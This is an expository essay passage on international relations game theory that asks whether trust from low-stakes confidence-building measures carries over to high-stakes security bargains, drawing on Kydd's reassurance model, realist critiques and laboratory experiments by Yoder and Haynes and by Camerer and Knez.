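# Whether Trust Built on Low-Stakes Cooperation Carries Over to High-Stakes Security Bargains

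## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

Rival states often deal with easy matters before dangerous ones. They set up a hotline between their capitals, exchange scientists, agree on common technical terms, or warn each other before military exercises. Diplomats call the hotlines, visits and warnings confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce fear and misreading without changing either side's forces. Many of the officials who negotiate them also hope that success on an easy matter will make a hard security bargain possible later. Some people now have the same hope for American–Chinese talks on artificial intelligence (AI).

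Suppose two rival governments have kept an easy agreement for some years. Should either now expect the other to keep a bargain even though it could gain by cheating? Carry-over occurs when cooperation on one matter changes beliefs or behaviour on another matter, or at higher stakes. Whether to expect it depends first on why both governments kept the easy agreement, which game theory can explain concisely.

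### Two kinds of bargain

Some agreements hold because nobody gains by breaking them. Others have to hold against a standing temptation to cheat.

The stag hunt is the usual model of an agreement that nobody gains by breaking. The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while each can catch a less valuable hare alone. In the table, one state chooses a row, its rival chooses a column, and each number is the first state's payoff. The rival's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

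| Stag hunt | Rival cooperates | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| State cooperates | 4 | −2 |
| State cheats | 2 | 0 |

If the rival cooperates, the state gets 4 by cooperating and only 2 by cheating, so it has no reason to cheat. If the rival cheats, the state gets −2 by cooperating and 0 by cheating, so it cheats to protect itself. Mutual cooperation and mutual cheating are therefore both stable, and both sides prefer mutual cooperation. The numbers are illustrative, but they keep the order of payoffs that *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) uses in its model of wary but peaceable states.

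The prisoner's dilemma differs in one payoff. A state that cheats while its rival cooperates now gets 6, more than it would get if both cooperated.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival cooperates | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| State cooperates | 4 | −2 |
| State cheats | 6 | 0 |

Cheating now gives a state a higher payoff whatever its rival does: 6 instead of 4 if the rival complies, and 0 instead of −2 if the rival cheats. Two states that reason this way get 0 each, though each would have got 4 if both had complied. An arms limit is the standard example. Each side would like the limit to hold, but would prefer to keep a few hidden missiles while the other side dismantles its own.

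In *Coordination and collaboration*, the political scientist Arthur Stein (1982) drew the distinction for international agreements. He argued that coordination enforces itself and can rest on convention alone, while collaboration needs a system to detect cheating and secure compliance. For Stein, a rule enforces itself only if breaking it hurts the violator at once, through the breach itself and not through the other side's later response. The rule against running a red light meets this test, and so does the use of a common vocabulary, because a government that abandons it garbles its own messages. Stein reserved "coordination" for cases where the parties want to avoid the same bad outcome but disagree about which alternative to choose, and he thought that a stag hunt called only for assurance about the other side's preferences. In the wider sense now common, a coordination problem is any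 situation in which neither side gains by breaking an agreement once it is made, which includes the stag hunt. A collaboration problem is one in which each side gains by cheating while the other complies.

The payoffs depend on the government as well as on the issue. Under the same arms treaty, one government may think a secret advantage is worth having, while another thinks it isn't worth the renewed rivalry. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, describes models of rivalry that build on this difference, in which each state is unsure whether the other has stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma preferences. A state with stag hunt preferences is a reciprocator, which prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other side, and a state with prisoner's dilemma preferences is an exploiter, which would rather cheat while the other cooperates.

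In an agreement on shared vocabulary, an exploiter's payoffs look much like a reciprocator's, so both keep the agreement for the same reason. An observer who has watched a rival keep it for ten years has therefore learned little about how that rival would treat an arms limit. Most of the doubt about whether trust carries over comes from this problem.

### Trust, and what can change it

Trust is a state's estimate of the probability that its rival would return cooperation rather than exploit it. Andrew Kydd, who built the best-known formal model of reassurance (acts meant to raise a rival's trust), defined it as the "belief that the other side prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting one's own cooperation". Wheeler (2008), who quotes this definition, thinks it is incomplete. He follows the philosopher Martin Hollis, who held that a pure egoist can never pass up a profitable chance to exploit,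 so real trust requires people to set their own advantage aside. That may well be true of trust between people, but a government deciding whether to sign a treaty still needs to estimate what the other side will do. If that estimate is a probability, we can calculate how high it must be for signing to be worthwhile.

In the stag hunt table, let p be the state's trust, and suppose that a reciprocator on the other side would cooperate. Cooperating then yields 4p − 2(1 − p) on average and cheating yields 2p, so cooperating is better once p exceeds 50%. Acemoglu and Wolitzky derive this cut-off in general form and add that peace needs enough trust on both sides. A state known to be a reciprocator will still arm if it mistrusts its rival, and the rival will foresee this and arm too.

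The cut-off rises with the stakes. If a state stood to lose 6 instead of 2 when its rival cheated, it would need trust of 75% before cooperation made sense. Trust that is enough for a small venture can therefore be too low for a large one, even if neither state's opinion of the other has changed.

Statements alone should do little to raise the estimate. A statement is cheap talk if exploiters can make it as easily as reciprocators can, and Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, gives this as the usual reason for discounting it. Costly signals, which are acts that an exploiter would be less willing to perform than a reciprocator, should raise the estimate more. Yoder stresses that such an act need not burden an honest sender at all, as long as it would burden a dishonest one.

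Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much this matters. Take a state whose trust in its rival stands at 30%, and imagine 1,000 possible rivals, 300 of them reciprocators and 700 exploiters. The rival now takes some cooperative step which reciprocators take 95% of the time and exploiters 90% of the time. Then 285 of the reciprocators take it, and so do 630 of the exploiters. Of the 915 rivals who took the step, 285 are reciprocators, and trust rises to

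0.30 × 0.95 / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.285 / 0.915 ≈ 31%.

If exploiters instead take the step only 20% of the time, 285 reciprocators still take it but only 140 exploiters do, so trust rises to 285/425, or about 67%. The rise comes entirely from exploiters' greater reluctance, since reciprocators behave the same way in both cases. The state's earlier trust of 31% was well below the 50% needed in the stag hunt table. Its trust of 67% exceeds that threshold, but not the 75% that the larger stakes would require.

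Repeated low-stakes cooperation builds trust slowly. Even if each step were fresh evidence, it would take sixteen to raise trust from 30% to 50%. Later steps add little new evidence, because a rival that found the first exchange of scientists harmless will probably find the tenth harmless too. A refusal is more informative than an acceptance. In the low-stakes case, 15 reciprocators and 70 exploiters refuse the step, so a rival that refuses has only an 18% probability of being a reciprocator.

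A government has to guess these percentages from its own theory of its rival. Yoder gives reasons to think that the two figures are often close. One reason is that an exploiter that expects to grow stronger gains by behaving well while it is weak, because good behaviour wards off opposition until it is strong enough not to worry about it. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, which cooperated with American-led institutions. Both a benign China and a hostile one that wanted to keep growing would have done this, so American observers could not easily tell which they faced.

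The other reason is that the informative signals are also risky for the reciprocators who would have to send them. A state can signal by sinking costs, which means giving something up now, or by tying its hands, which means making it more damaging to go back on its word. Tying its hands does no harm to an honest state, since it means to keep its word anyway. Yoder finds few pure examples of this in reassurance, however. Arms cuts, lopsided arms agreements and one-sided economic dependence all leave even an honest state more exposed, to third parties or to the rival itself, so honest states hold back. Suppose that a step is so risky that 40% of reciprocators take it and 10% of exploiters do. Taking it would raise trust from 30% to about 63%, but most reciprocators would never take it.

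### Three routes from easy to hard

Revealing intentions is only one way an easy agreement might help a hard one, and it is the one the arithmetic above describes. It works only if exploiters would tend to avoid the easy agreement and if what the agreement reveals bears on the later bargain. Yoder quotes Kydd's suggestion that two states might reassure each other with a trade treaty and then move on to a security treaty, but objects that a state's goals can be compatible with its rival's on one issue and clash on another. A good record on tariffs may therefore show only that a state is a good partner on tariffs. Evidence that this happened would be officials who came to trust the rival more because it took a step they thought an exploiter would have refused.

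A record of cooperation can also create a habit or an expectation without either side learning about the other's motives. The stag hunt has two stable outcomes, and in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's version with simultaneous moves, mutual hostility remains possible even when trust is high on both sides. Two reciprocators can stay hostile because each expects the other to. Past cooperation, even over trifles, gives them a reason to expect cooperation next time. This can work only where both sides have stag hunt payoffs, since habit does little to stop a side from defecting to get the 6 in the prisoner's dilemma table. Evidence of this effect would be cooperation that lasts or spreads while each side's private judgement of the other's aims does not change.

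The third possibility is that easy cooperation builds tools and contacts, such as a telephone line, a measuring technique, or a list of people who answer each other's calls. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's work on repeated rivalry suggests why these could matter. They distinguish mistrust (doubt about the other side's preferences or capabilities), misperception (misreading what it did), and misunderstanding (doubt about what it saw or how much it trusts). In their repeated game, the two sides take turns to move first, and a peaceful move sometimes looks hostile to the other side. Two peaceable states eventually recognize each other as peaceable and settle into cooperation if both can see when a misreading has occurred. But if only the misreading side knows what it saw, a single error can start a long spiral of conflict, which is permanent in some versions of the game.

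The players in that game consider only the current round, so it is more an illustration than a forecast. Still, a channel that lets one government learn how another interpreted its conduct would make the more hopeful version more likely. Where this route worked, we would expect the later agreement to use an instrument, a procedure or a group of people that the earlier one created.

A historical case may fail on one route and succeed on another, so each case needs to be judged separately on each route. For example, a joint scientific measurement can provide the method that a later treaty needs without changing either government's opinion of the other.

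### Trust in a state, in a leader, in a method

"Trust between two countries" can mean trust in a state, whose interests and institutions outlast any government, or trust in the person who runs it, and one can exist without the other. Yarhi-Milo studied more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on how the United States saw the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term, and how Britain saw Nazi Germany before the Second World War. She found that political leaders relied on vivid information, especially their own impressions from meeting their counterparts, and sometimes disregarded costly signals, while intelligence services focused on the adversary's weapons. A step that wins over a president may therefore not persuade intelligence analysts, who may care more than the president does about a scrapped missile.

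Her findings also complicate the use of Bayes' rule, in which a surprising act always changes the estimate somewhat. Yarhi-Milo expects that some decision-makers will not change their estimates at all, and that those who begin as hawks will read even a costly concession as a trick or a product of the rival's domestic troubles. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* makes the related argument that states with compatible preferences often fail to cooperate because policy-makers draw wrong conclusions about the other side's motives. Trust in a particular leader is also lost when that leader leaves office.

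Trusting a technical method means believing only that a seismometer, an inspection procedure or a laboratory test gives a true reading whoever operates it. This requires no opinion about the rival's character, so verification (checks on whether the other side is complying) can replace some of the trust that a hard bargain would otherwise need.

In the prisoner's dilemma table, suppose inspectors would catch cheating with probability q, early enough for the victim to stop complying, so that both sides get 0. Cheating then yields 6 × (1 − q) on average, which is less than the 4 from complying if q is above one third, so even an exploiter would comply. Early warning would also help a reciprocator. If it cut the reciprocator's loss when cheated from 2 to 1 in the stag hunt table, the reciprocator would need only 33% trust instead of 50%, and 33% is close to the level it had after the low-stakes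 step in the example. Acemoglu and Wolitzky report that, in repeated prisoner's dilemmas generally, whether cooperation can last depends on how precisely the players can observe each other and how much they value the future.

The replacement is only partial, because a government must still believe that the inspectors can see the activity that matters, that the rival will not expel them when it suits, and that a warning would come in time to act on. If cheating could bring a decisive advantage before anyone noticed, no realistic value of q settles the matter.

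### Two opposed expectations

Functionalism is the theory that cooperation spreads from field to field. Its best-known founder, David Mitrany, published *A Working Peace System* in 1943. *From the Private to the Public and Back Again* (Rosenboim, 2013) recounts that he wanted states to organise their relations around practical economic and social needs rather than ideology, which would eventually "make frontiers meaningless". He admired the Tennessee Valley Authority, a New Deal public body, as a model of administration, and he influenced the design of some United Nations agencies. Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, reworked the idea into neo-functionalism, with Western Europe as his main case. He relied less on needs and more on politics. He argued that groups that profit from a common authority in one sector press for it in neighbouring sectors, a process he called spillover.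 Both versions explain cooperation through habits, tools and contacts, and neither needs a government to work out whether its neighbour is an exploiter, which is a weakness when the field is security. A French reassessment, *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?*, objects that Mitrany's faith in common needs ultimately implies that experts can settle political conflicts through debate.

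Realists, who hold that states must look after their own safety because they have no common authority above them, expect little from any of this. The political scientist Sebastian Rosato has pressed the case furthest. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), he argued that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour reliably reveals its intentions, and he applied the argument to the United States and China in a 2015 policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*. In his account, only a handful of people know a great power's plans for using force, and they can lie about them. Both peaceful and aggressive states have reasons to misrepresent their intentions. Joining an institution proves little, because nobody can make a powerful state obey its rules. Even if others read a state's intentions correctly today, those intentions may change when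 new leaders arrive or the balance of power shifts. Rosato concluded that the two countries were bound for intense security competition, and he returned to the subject at length in *Intentions in great power politics* (2021).

Rosato's articles drew replies, including one from Kydd in Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*. Part of the disagreement is about the standard of proof. Rosato asks whether a great power can be confident of another's peaceful intentions, and he is probably right that it seldom can. The cut-off in the stag hunt table is lower, and a state that is 67% confident can have good reason to cooperate. Yoder argues that reassurance is harder than its advocates suppose but possible under certain conditions. Rosato's point about change over time is a bigger problem for carry-over, because the hard bargain may come years after the easy step,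 with different people in charge. It matters less for the tools that the easy step leaves behind, since a measuring instrument works just as well under the next government if that government allows its use.

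## A model of reassurance and its test in the laboratory

Kydd's disagreement with Rosato rests on a two-round game. Kydd published the first version in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and developed it in chapter 7 of his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). His main result is that two reciprocators can reassure each other if reciprocators will run greater risks than exploiters to reach mutual cooperation. He applied it to Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions at the end of the Cold War. Because each round concerns a different matter, the game can show how much the first matter has to be worth before either side can learn anything from it about the second.

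### The two-round game

In the model, two states deal with each other twice. Each knows whether it is a reciprocator or an exploiter, but has only an estimate of the other's type, called its trust t. In the first round, both choose at the same time whether to cooperate or cheat. Each then sees what the other did and revises its trust by Bayes' rule. In the second round, they choose again.

The first-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by α, the stakes ratio. If α is 0.2, the first round is worth a fifth as much as the second, and if α is 1, the two rounds are worth the same.

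The payoffs below are those that Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, used when they tested the game on volunteers.

| Payoff in the second round | Reciprocator | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 2/3 |
| It cheats, the other cooperates | 2/3 | 1 |
| Both cheat | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| It cooperates, the other cheats | 0 | 0 |

The two types differ only in the first two rows. Kydd assumes that both value their security, so a state that cooperates with a cheat loses the same amount whichever type it is. Only the exploiter gives something up by returning cooperation, and all of Kydd's results depend on this difference.

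No round follows the second, so exploiters cheat in it. A reciprocator cooperates if its trust has reached 50%, the same cut-off as in the earlier stag hunt table. If t starts below 50%, the second bargain fails even between two reciprocators, unless the first round raises trust to at least that level.

### What the two states may do

An equilibrium is a set of plans and beliefs in which no state can do better by changing only its own plan, and the beliefs fit what the other side does. Yoder and Haynes describe four that matter here, and which one applies depends on trust and α.

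When trust is high and the first step is small, both types cooperate in the first round, which game theorists call pooling. Trust doesn't change, but it was already above 50%, so reciprocators cooperate again in the second round and exploiters cheat them. If trust is two thirds and the first step is worth a fifth of the later bargain, every rival cooperates in the first round and one in three then breaks the big agreement. Until then, an outside observer would probably have said the relationship had succeeded in building trust.

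When trust is low and the first step is large, reciprocators won't risk cooperating, and both types cheat in both rounds. This is also pooling, and it is roughly the world offensive realists describe, in which uncertainty about others' intentions forces great powers to assume the worst and compete for power.

When trust is low and the first step is small, each exploiter in equilibrium takes the step with some probability, and reciprocators respond by risking the later bargain some of the time. If no exploiter took the step, taking it would prove good faith, and exploiters would then profit from taking it. If every exploiter took it, it would prove nothing, reciprocators would avoid the later bargain, and the exploiters would have given something up for no return. If trust starts at one third, the step can raise it to 50% only if no more than half of exploiters take it.

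Kydd's theory depends on the last equilibrium, which game theorists call a separating equilibrium. When trust is low and the first step is moderate in size, reciprocators cooperate in the first round and exploiters cheat. Each state then knows the other's type, and two reciprocators cooperate in the full bargain.

In a fifth equilibrium, every state cheats in both rounds whatever the trust and the stakes, because no state gains by being the only one to cooperate. Kydd sets it aside, as do Yoder and Haynes, on the ground that states with enough trust would be unlikely to choose the worse outcome when a better one is available. That is reasonable for a model of signalling, but it means the model assumes a shared expectation of cooperation, which might otherwise have to come from a habit of cooperating.

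### How large the first step must be

The payoffs in the table determine what size of step separates the types. A step separates them if reciprocators cooperate in the first round, exploiters cheat, and neither type would rather do something else.

An exploiter that pretends to be a reciprocator gives up α/3 whatever its rival does. Against a rival that cooperates it gets two thirds instead of 1, and against one that cheats it gets 0 instead of one third, all multiplied by α. What it hopes to gain is a victim. With probability t the rival is a reciprocator, which will now cooperate in the second round, so that the exploiter gets 1 instead of one third. The pretence doesn't pay if

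α/3 ≥ 2t/3, which means α ≥ 2t.

For a reciprocator, cooperating in the first round is a bet. It gains α/3 if the rival is a reciprocator and loses α/3 if the rival is an exploiter, so on average the bet is worth α(2t − 1)/3, which is negative when t is below one half. Against that, with probability t it secures cooperation in the second round and gets 1 instead of one third. The bet is worth making if

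2t/3 ≥ α(1 − 2t)/3, which means α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

For trust below one half, then, the first step fully separates the types when

2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

Once trust reaches one half, the upper limit disappears because the first step is then at least a fair bet on its own, but the lower limit remains.

The result can be checked against the predictions that Yoder and Haynes list for the 18 combinations in their experiment.

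| Prior trust | α = 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | mixed | mixed | mixed | separate | separate | all cheat |
| 1/2 | all cooperate | all cooperate | all cooperate | all cooperate | separate | separate |
| 2/3 | all cooperate | all cooperate | all cooperate | all cooperate | all cooperate | separate |

The table entries give the first-round behaviour of the two types. At trust of one third, the formula gives a range from 0.67 to 2, and Yoder and Haynes predict separation at steps of 0.8 and 1. The step of 2 is on the upper limit, where a reciprocator expects 11/9 whether it cooperates or cheats, and they count it as mutual cheating. The lower limit is 1 at trust of one half and 1.33 at trust of two thirds. Both limits match the table, although the step of 1 at trust of one half is also a tie, which they count as separation.

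The next table applies the formula to lower levels of trust.

| Trust (t) | Smallest separating step (α) | Largest separating step (α) |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.100 | 0.111 |
| 0.5% | 0.0100 | 0.0101 |

A more suspicious state needs a smaller step to reassure its rival. An exploiter with little trust thinks its rival is probably an exploiter too, so it sees little chance of taking advantage of that rival in the second round. A small sacrifice is then enough to deter it from pretending to be trustworthy.

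The first rows are discouraging for diplomats who hope to start small. A state whose trust stands at 30% needs a first step worth at least 60% of the later bargain, and few confidence-building measures are worth close to 60% of an arms treaty. A step worth a hundredth of the later bargain fully separates the types only when trust lies between 0.495% and 0.5%, when the states are almost certain they face an exploiter. At trust of one third, exploiters would prefer to take such a step. They would be indifferent between taking it and refusing only if reciprocators went on to cooperate in the second round with probability α/(2t), which is 30% for a step worth a fifth of the bargain and 1.5% for a step worth a hundredth.

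These figures depend on the payoffs. If a state that cooperates with a cheat loses three times as much, so that the bottom row of the payoff table is −2/3 for both types, the range of workable first steps at trust of one third shrinks from 0.67–2 to about 0.29–0.40. The first step can then be smaller, but there is less room for error in its size. A step worth a hundredth of the bargain still separates the types only when trust is about 1.5%.

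All this assumes that an exploiter is tempted to cheat in the first matter. Suppose instead that the first matter is a shared technical vocabulary, on which an exploiter's payoffs are the same as a reciprocator's. An exploiter that joins then gains α/3 if the rival joins, loses α/3 if the rival doesn't, and stands to gain 2t/3 later, just as a reciprocator does. It will therefore join whenever a reciprocator would, and the lower limit rises until it meets the upper one. No value of α separates the types, so joining a step on which nobody can gain by cheating is no evidence of motives, whatever the step's size.

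### Too cheap to inform, too risky to take

Kydd proves that a step of the right size exists on a continuous scale. Governments have to find one among the steps available to them, and offensive realists doubt that they can. They emphasize the two difficulties that Yoder raised, that exploiters also take the safe steps and that reciprocators are reluctant to take the informative ones. Yoder and Haynes call this the "Goldilocks problem" because the conditions have to be just right.

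In *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, Montgomery (2006) examined whether states can use their military forces to show peaceful motives. In a security dilemma, states that mean no harm come into conflict because neither can be sure of the other. A state can try to show peaceful motives by changing its forces, for example by buying weapons that are good only for defence. If defence has the advantage, however, exploiters buy defensive weapons too, and a peaceful state has to make very large concessions to stand out from them. More generally, acts that would show peaceful motives often leave a state more exposed to aggressors. Montgomery found that a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only when offensive and defensive weapons are distinguishable and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. He illustrated the argument with the naval race between Britain and Germany,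 Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts and Gorbachev's arms control policies.

Rosato similarly argues that conduct is a poor guide to intentions. Rosato (2026) extends this view in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, arguing that great powers are always in a security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. His 2021 book offers historical support. It examines periods in which two powers supposedly trusted each other, including Britain and the United States during their rapprochement and France and Germany in the early interwar years, and concludes that they continued to mistrust each other and struggle for advantage.

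Kydd's answer is that states which trust each other less should start with smaller steps. In his 2005 book he wrote that security seekers can find suitable signals "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". He reasons that both types in the payoff table run the same risk when they cooperate, but only the exploiter also forgoes a profit, so at any level of trust there must be some size of step that reciprocators will accept and exploiters won't. The derivation above supports this, since the upper limit is above the lower one for every t greater than zero. The claim that no informative step can exist is therefore wrong, at least for states that behave like those in the game.

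The arithmetic supports the sceptics' remaining claim, that governments will seldom find the step. The largest separating step is 1/(1 − 2t) times the smallest, where t is the level of trust. At trust of one third that is a factor of 3, which leaves plenty of room for error, but at 10% the factor is 1.25, and at 1% it is 1.02. Two deeply suspicious governments would have to agree on what a hypothetical future treaty was worth, while each guessed how far the other trusted it. They would then have to pick a first step accurate to within a few per cent, which is more precise than arms cuts and inspections allow.

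Unequal trust adds a further difficulty. Yoder and Haynes give both sides the same t for convenience, and report that Kydd's conclusions hold without that assumption. With their payoffs, though, a state whose trust is 10% needs a step between 0.20 and 0.25, and a state whose trust is 30% needs one between 0.60 and 1.50. These ranges don't overlap, so no step worth the same fraction of the later bargain to both sides could separate the types on both sides, and the more trusting state would have to stake more.

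A reciprocator's step in this game is a signal because it is risky. The reciprocator may come out ahead in the first round, but that depends on what the rival does. If the rival had no way of exploiting the step, a reciprocator would gain α/3 whatever the rival did and would have no reason to hold back. The upper limit would disappear, leaving only the requirement that α be at least 2t. Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR* summarizes a similar argument by the political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors, that domestic policy choices are often more useful than arms reductions for building trust between rivals. A government that changes its domestic policies gives a rival little to exploit. This works only if the two types want different things at home and the rival knows which domestic choices go with which intentions abroad.

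Kydd's model does not cover Rosato's point that intentions change over time, because a state in the model keeps the same type in both rounds.

### When states can only talk

*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) seems at first to refute Kydd. It shows formally that two states may be unable to cooperate even when each is certain that both would return cooperation.

In their model, the states are unsure what situation they are in. If military technology favours attack, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it favours defence, they are in a stag hunt. Each state privately measures the technology with a small error, and higher readings favour defence more. Suppose that a state must be 75% sure of its rival's cooperation before cooperating itself, as in the earlier example of a stag hunt with larger losses. A state whose reading clearly favours attack will cheat.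 If any state did cooperate, there would be a lowest reading at which it would do so. A state with that reading would think its rival's reading equally likely to be lower or higher, and a rival with a lower reading would cheat. It would therefore put the chance of cooperation at no more than 50%, and would cheat too. So there can be no lowest cooperative reading, and no state cooperates, however strongly its own reading favours defence.

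Acharya and Ramsay treat this chain of doubts about doubts as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how others see them. They think it fits the outbreak of the First World War, when governments were unsure whether attack or defence had the advantage, much better than the outbreak of the Second.

They then let the states talk before acting. Whatever a state plans to do, it is better off if its rival cooperates, so a state that means to cheat will send the message most likely to win cooperation. In two versions of the game, talk doesn't help when only one side may speak and chooses from a finite list of messages. It also doesn't help when both sides may speak and each has two messages, as long as a state loses little by cheating a cooperative rival. Their proof of this last result covers states that would need to be more than 87.5% sure of each other, and they don't know how far the result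 extends beyond those states.

Every signal in the model is cheap talk. A state can say that it will cooperate, but it has no first round in which to take an action that an exploiter would find costly. Acharya and Ramsay left costly signals out to isolate the effect of diplomacy, and they suspect that such signals would often work. Yoder and Haynes make the same point when they argue that the result does not undermine Kydd's theory. The result is better evidence against expecting much from joint statements and declarations of good intent.

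Cooperation becomes possible again in the model if a state needs to be less than 50% sure of its rival before it cooperates. The result also depends on the readings being private. If both states saw the same measurement, and each knew that the other had seen it, neither would have to worry that its rival had a slightly worse reading, and they could cooperate if they were in a stag hunt. A joint measurement might therefore help even two governments that already think well of each other.

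### The game with real players

Yoder and Haynes tested whether people behave like Kydd's states in an experiment at Purdue University with 321 participants, almost all undergraduates. They ran 18 sessions and collected 8,046 observations. Each session repeated the game 24 to 43 times, with new random pairs each time. Both players in a pair knew the chance that each was a reciprocator, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds, and each knew their own type but not their partner's. The first step was worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2 times as much as the second round, which paid the amounts in the table above in dollars.

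The players made their first choice simultaneously and then saw what their partner had done. Before the second round they guessed the partner's type, earning 50 cents for a correct guess, and stated how sure they were, from 50% to 100%. This let Yoder and Haynes observe players' beliefs as well as their choices.

They deliberately chose conditions that favoured the theory. In preliminary trials with trust at one third only, cooperation was far below what Kydd's model implies, and it was most successful at smaller steps than expected. They then added the two higher levels of trust, reasoning that a theory that failed under such conditions would deserve little further attention. Under the final settings, Kydd's model implies that reciprocators would cooperate in the first round in 17 of the 18 combinations, and that pairs of reciprocators would always cooperate in the second round in 14 of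 them.

The main result is that, among pairs of reciprocators, second-round cooperation was most common after medium-sized first steps and least common after the smallest and largest. This inverse U appeared at all three levels of trust and was statistically significant at the highest and lowest.

Each half of the sceptics' objection fits one end of this curve quite well. When the first step was worth 0.2, reciprocators sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals, against an average of 50% across the three levels of prior trust, so a player learned very little from a partner's cooperation. When the step was worth 2, reciprocators sent nearly 85% of the signals, but few players were willing to send one. Reciprocators cooperated about equally often at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and less often at larger steps. Exploiters' cooperation fell earlier, with a steep drop between 0.2 and 0.4. The difference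 between the types was therefore largest in the middle of the scale, as Kydd's theory requires. The larger the first step, the more a partner's cooperation raised players' stated trust, and the more often reciprocators went on to cooperate after both sides had cooperated in the first round.

The amount of cooperation was much less encouraging. Across all levels of trust, second-round success among pairs of reciprocators peaked at just over 40%, after a first step worth 0.6. It peaked at 54% at the highest level of trust, where the model predicts that every such pair succeeds. At the lowest level, between 60% and 80% of reciprocator pairs failed to cooperate in the second round even when the first step was worth between 0.4 and 1. Both players in these pairs wanted mutual cooperation and apparently understood the rules, and the first step was about the size that the theory recommends.

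Reassurance was less successful when initial trust was low, which contradicts Kydd's claim that low trust should be no obstacle. But Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that his model has a narrower range of workable steps when trust is lower, so some drop in success is unsurprising even if the mechanism is sound.

The curve also appeared where the model doesn't predict it. With trust at one half or two thirds, reciprocators should have cooperated in the second round after any first step, because their trust was already high enough. Many didn't, and reciprocators cooperated more often after a partner had taken an informative risk. People seem to want more reassurance than Kydd's rational states do, so an informative first step may matter even between parties who already trust each other fairly well.

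Part of the shortfall came from pessimism. Yoder and Haynes found that reciprocators cheated in 43.4% of the situations where cooperating in the first round would have earned them more, given how other participants actually behaved. With trust at two thirds and a first step worth 0.6, cooperating in the first round earned 91 cents on average, while cheating earned 65 cents.

After seeing a partner cooperate, reciprocators who had cheated also raised their trust less, by 19 percentage points on average compared with 25 for those who had cooperated. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who had cooperated. Yoder and Haynes conclude that some people are disposed to assume the worst, and that offensive realism may describe such people even though it fails as an account of how rational states must behave. Other explanations could account for some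 of the gap. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that some players may simply have disliked risk. A player who has just cheated a partner may also find it convenient to think badly of that partner.

These results partly support both sides of the dispute over reassurance. Kydd is right that a costly first step distinguishes the types and that observers respond to it, which is more than one would expect from Rosato's position. The sceptics are right that reciprocators often fail to reach each other, especially from a low starting point. The results don't support the hope that small gestures build up to large bargains. The smallest steps in the experiment were the least informative, and even these were a fifth the size of the later bargain, far larger relative to the stakes than most diplomatic gestures.

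### From students to governments

Yoder and Haynes give two reasons why a student sample is good enough. If foreign-policy officials reason more carefully than undergraduates, they should follow the model's logic more closely, so the inverse U should hold for them as well. Many participants also studied economics in a strong department and could follow the incentives. Alex Mintz and colleagues had earlier found that students and military officers made different choices and gathered information differently. Yoder and Haynes reply that the officers in that study responded to realistic stories, whereas an abstract game with fixed payments leaves less room for such differences.

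This argument supports the shape of the curve better than its height. As they concede, officials more rational than students might reach mutual cooperation more often than 40% or 54% of the time. But there is reason to doubt that officials are more rational in the relevant way, since the leaders Yarhi-Milo studied gave more weight to personal impressions than to costly signals. The experiment provides no direct evidence on whether they are.

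The experiment also left out most of what makes the real problem hard. Players knew the exact chance that their partner was a reciprocator, the exact size of each step, and what each type of partner would gain by cheating. Governments have to estimate all three, and rivals have reasons to mislead them. A player who cooperated with a cheat at full stakes lost only 33 cents. But the players also met strangers once, for two rounds, and could not talk, whereas governments have long histories with each other and embassies through which to communicate. Other experimenters have let pairs move through several levels of rising stakes. Because some of these differences made reassurance easier in the laboratory and others made it harder, it is hard to say whether the results exaggerate or understate its difficulty.

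Inexperience doesn't seem to explain the failures. Yoder and Haynes compared early and late repetitions within each session and found no meaningful change in behaviour. Some groups played the game more than 40 times, while an official might negotiate only a handful of security bargains in a career.

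## Experiments that move players from easy games to hard ones

In Kydd's model, success on a step where nobody gains by cheating gives no reason to expect better behaviour later, but a habit or an expectation of cooperation might still carry over. Experimenters have tested for this by having volunteers play a coordination game and then a prisoner's dilemma, and comparing them with volunteers who played only the dilemma. Some found a large improvement and others found none.

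### Partners who stay together

Camerer and Knez (2000), in *Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency*, had pairs of students play five periods of a "weak-link" game and then five periods of a prisoner's dilemma. In the weak-link game, each player picks a number from 1 to 7, and earnings depend heavily on the lower of the two numbers. If both pick 7, each earns $1.30, and if both pick 1, each earns 70 cents. A player who picks 7 when the partner picks 1 earns only 10 cents. Nobody gains by going below the partner's number, so the game is a stag hunt with seven choices instead of two.

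In the dilemma the players again picked numbers from 1 to 7, but now each step up cost a player 10 cents and gave the partner 20. If both players picked 7, each earned $2.10, and if both picked 1, each earned $1.50. A player who picked 1 against a 7 earned $2.70, while the partner earned 90 cents. Players kept the same anonymous partner for both games and learned about the second game only after the first was over. Twenty-four students played the weak-link game and then the dilemma, while a control group of 20 played the dilemma twice.

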